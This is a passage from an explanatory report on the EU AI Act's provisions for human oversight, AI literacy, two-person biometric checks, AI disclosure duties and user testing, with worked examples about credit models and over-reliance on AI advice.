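The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so the bank could reserve oversight for experienced officers or train newer ones to do it.

The article sets no test of competence, and organisations may not be able to rely on seniority instead. Among the radiologists and bail judges described earlier, years of experience did not reliably predict who used algorithmic advice well.

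Even an overseer who catches many errors can make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a credit model makes 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. If the overseer corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones, the bank gains 4 correct decisions but loses 4.5, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. The Act's aim, however, is to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so oversight could still be worthwhile if the four corrected errors were serious and the ones the overseer introduced were minor.

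Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, also argues in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. He notes that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

The requirement for support may matter as much as the choice of person. In the alien puzzles, time pressure made people accept more flawed recommendations. A bank that appointed careful officers but gave them two minutes per loan could lose much of the benefit of choosing them. Authority matters too, since an officer who spots an error but needs a manager's approval to override the model may leave it uncorrected.

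Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the logs showed when officers overrode the model, the bank could find out who almost never did. The bank would rarely know within six months which decisions had been wrong, because borrowers can take years to default, but it could keep the logs for longer if the system's purpose called for it.

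Article 4, on AI literacy, comes closest to tailoring by individual. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, including systems that are not high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows how the Omnibus weakened the article. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, taking into account what staff already know. The bank could therefore give a new officer and a data scientist different courses, but it need not guarantee that either reaches a particular level.

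The European Union justified this change by citing organisations' reports that a strict duty would not suit all of them, and evidence that it burdened smaller companies. Once it applies, Article 26 will still require people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

### Two people checking a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

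The rule makes decisions depend less on any one person's habits. Suppose half of an organisation's staff are over-reliers who accept 80% of wrong matches, and the other half are careful and accept 20%. If two people decide independently, the chance that both accept a wrong match is the product of their individual rates:

| Pair | Wrong matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Two over-reliers | 64% |
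| One over-relier and one careful person | 16% |
| Two careful people | 4% |

A person chosen at random would accept 50% of wrong matches, while a random pair would accept 25%. If the organisation could identify the staff who over-rely on the AI and pair each with a careful colleague, the figure would fall to 16%. The Act does not require organisations to measure or pair staff in this way.

These figures are probably optimistic, because some wrong matches look convincing to everyone. Suppose instead that all staff are alike, but half of the wrong matches fool 80% of them and the other half fool 20%. Then 34% of wrong matches would get past both people. The requirement to check separately at least stops the second person from copying the first. A double check also confirms fewer correct matches. If each person confirms 95% of them, both will confirm only about 90%.

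### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that users must be informed clearly at the start of their first interaction, in a way that meets accessibility requirements. A blind user may therefore need a notice that a screen reader can read aloud, but it must contain the same information as everyone else's.

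The duty covers both professional and consumer systems, but only those designed for a two-way exchange. An assistant that discusses applications with loan officers would be covered unless it was obviously AI, but a model that only displays a credit score probably would not be.

To judge whether it is obvious that a system is AI, providers take the viewpoint of an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. This single standard could leave less experienced users unprotected. The law firm Covington reports that the Commission's draft guidelines addressed this by having providers consider the target audience, including its level of AI literacy and any children, elderly people or people with disabilities in it. The provider of a homework assistant could meet such a test by telling every user that the assistant is AI, without finding out each user's age.

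Sources differ on whether and when these guidelines were adopted. TrustArc's *AI Act* (2026), a compliance company's alert, describes them as non-binding and adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved only their content that day, and they would apply after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes them as adopted and offers translations. Article 50 applies regardless of the guidelines' status, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Providers of systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but they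 get no extension for the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

The Commission expects disclosure to help people calibrate their trust, but people can know that an adviser is an AI system without knowing how accurate it is. Participants in most experiments on AI advice knew where the advice came from, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Even if disclosure does not improve people's decisions, it can prevent them from being deceived about whom they are talking to, which is a good reason for it.

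Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell the people they use it on. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A shop would have to tell customers if its assistant listened for frustration in their voices and then offered simpler explanations. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work, so an employer generally could not tailor an interface this way.

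### Testing with each group of users

Microsoft's researchers recommend testing safeguards on users and warn that measures against over-reliance can backfire, as answering first did in the university experiment. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) sets out three design goals based on what prevented people in several studies from relying on AI appropriately. The goals inform a framework that helps product teams find and reduce the risk of over-reliance.

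A test can also check whether each intended group can use a product safely. Suppose a company makes an AI tool for adjusting medication that both nurses and patients will use. It could test the tool in four steps:

1. Recruit nurses and patients separately.
2. Give them realistic tasks without coaching, including some in which the AI's advice is wrong.
3. Record each mistake and ask the participant what led to it.
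4. Change the design, then test it again.

If a share p of a group would make a particular mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the company tests 15 patients, it has a 79% chance of seeing a mistake that 10% of patients would make. If only five of the 15 people tested were patients, the chance would fall to 41%. Recruiting enough people from each group is therefore worthwhile even if the company plans to give everyone the same display.

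A test this small cannot establish that nurses and patients need different displays. The measured gap in over-reliance between two groups of 15 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if each participant saw ten wrong recommendations and people differed as much as they did in the alien puzzles. The company would also need to compare at least two displays within each group.

Testing some groups requires sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 4a of the amended Act allows organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. Many audits of chatbots already use invented user profiles instead of real people's data. The permission covers work on bias, so a company could not rely on it to personalise displays for people with a particular illness.

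### Age, role and preference as grounds for different treatment

OpenAI tailors ChatGPT by age. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company had added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. It explained that teenagers' developmental needs differ from adults'. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a summary on an AI security site, lists four principles: put safety before competing values, encourage real-world support, talk to teenagers as teenagers, and be transparent about what the assistant is.

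According to GuardML, OpenAI also uses software that predicts users' ages. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that such software correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of adults. It would apply the teenage rules to 90 teenagers and 90 adults, and miss 10 teenagers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each error is. If giving a teenager the adult version is nine times as harmful as giving an adult the teenage version, the company should apply the teenage rules to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18.

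The main argument for these rules is that they protect children. The experiments on AI advice described earlier mostly recruited adults and university students, so they don't directly show how 13-year-olds rely on chatbots. OpenAI's rules also don't support different displays for older adults, and age did not predict reliance in the event-planning experiment.

The AI Act distinguishes people mainly by role. An employer already knows who is responsible for overseeing a system, so it does not need to predict anything from their behaviour. Some differences in what people need also follow from their roles. A person responsible for stopping a system needs a stop button, while an applicant needs to know that the bank used AI in the decision about them. From December 2027, deployers of Annex III systems will have to tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. But role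 is a poor indicator of how well someone judges advice, since two officers with the same responsibilities may accept very different numbers of wrong recommendations.

Tailoring an interface to preferences users have expressed avoids guessing who they are and gives them some control. It works less well when users do not know what a preference will remove. Chatbots that stored a preference for short, simple answers often left out critical information without telling the user.

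Article 13 deals with a similar problem by requiring providers' instructions to be concise but still cover everything on the article's list, including known circumstances that could reduce accuracy. The bank's interface could likewise let officers hide long explanations but always warn them when an application is of a kind the model often gets wrong.
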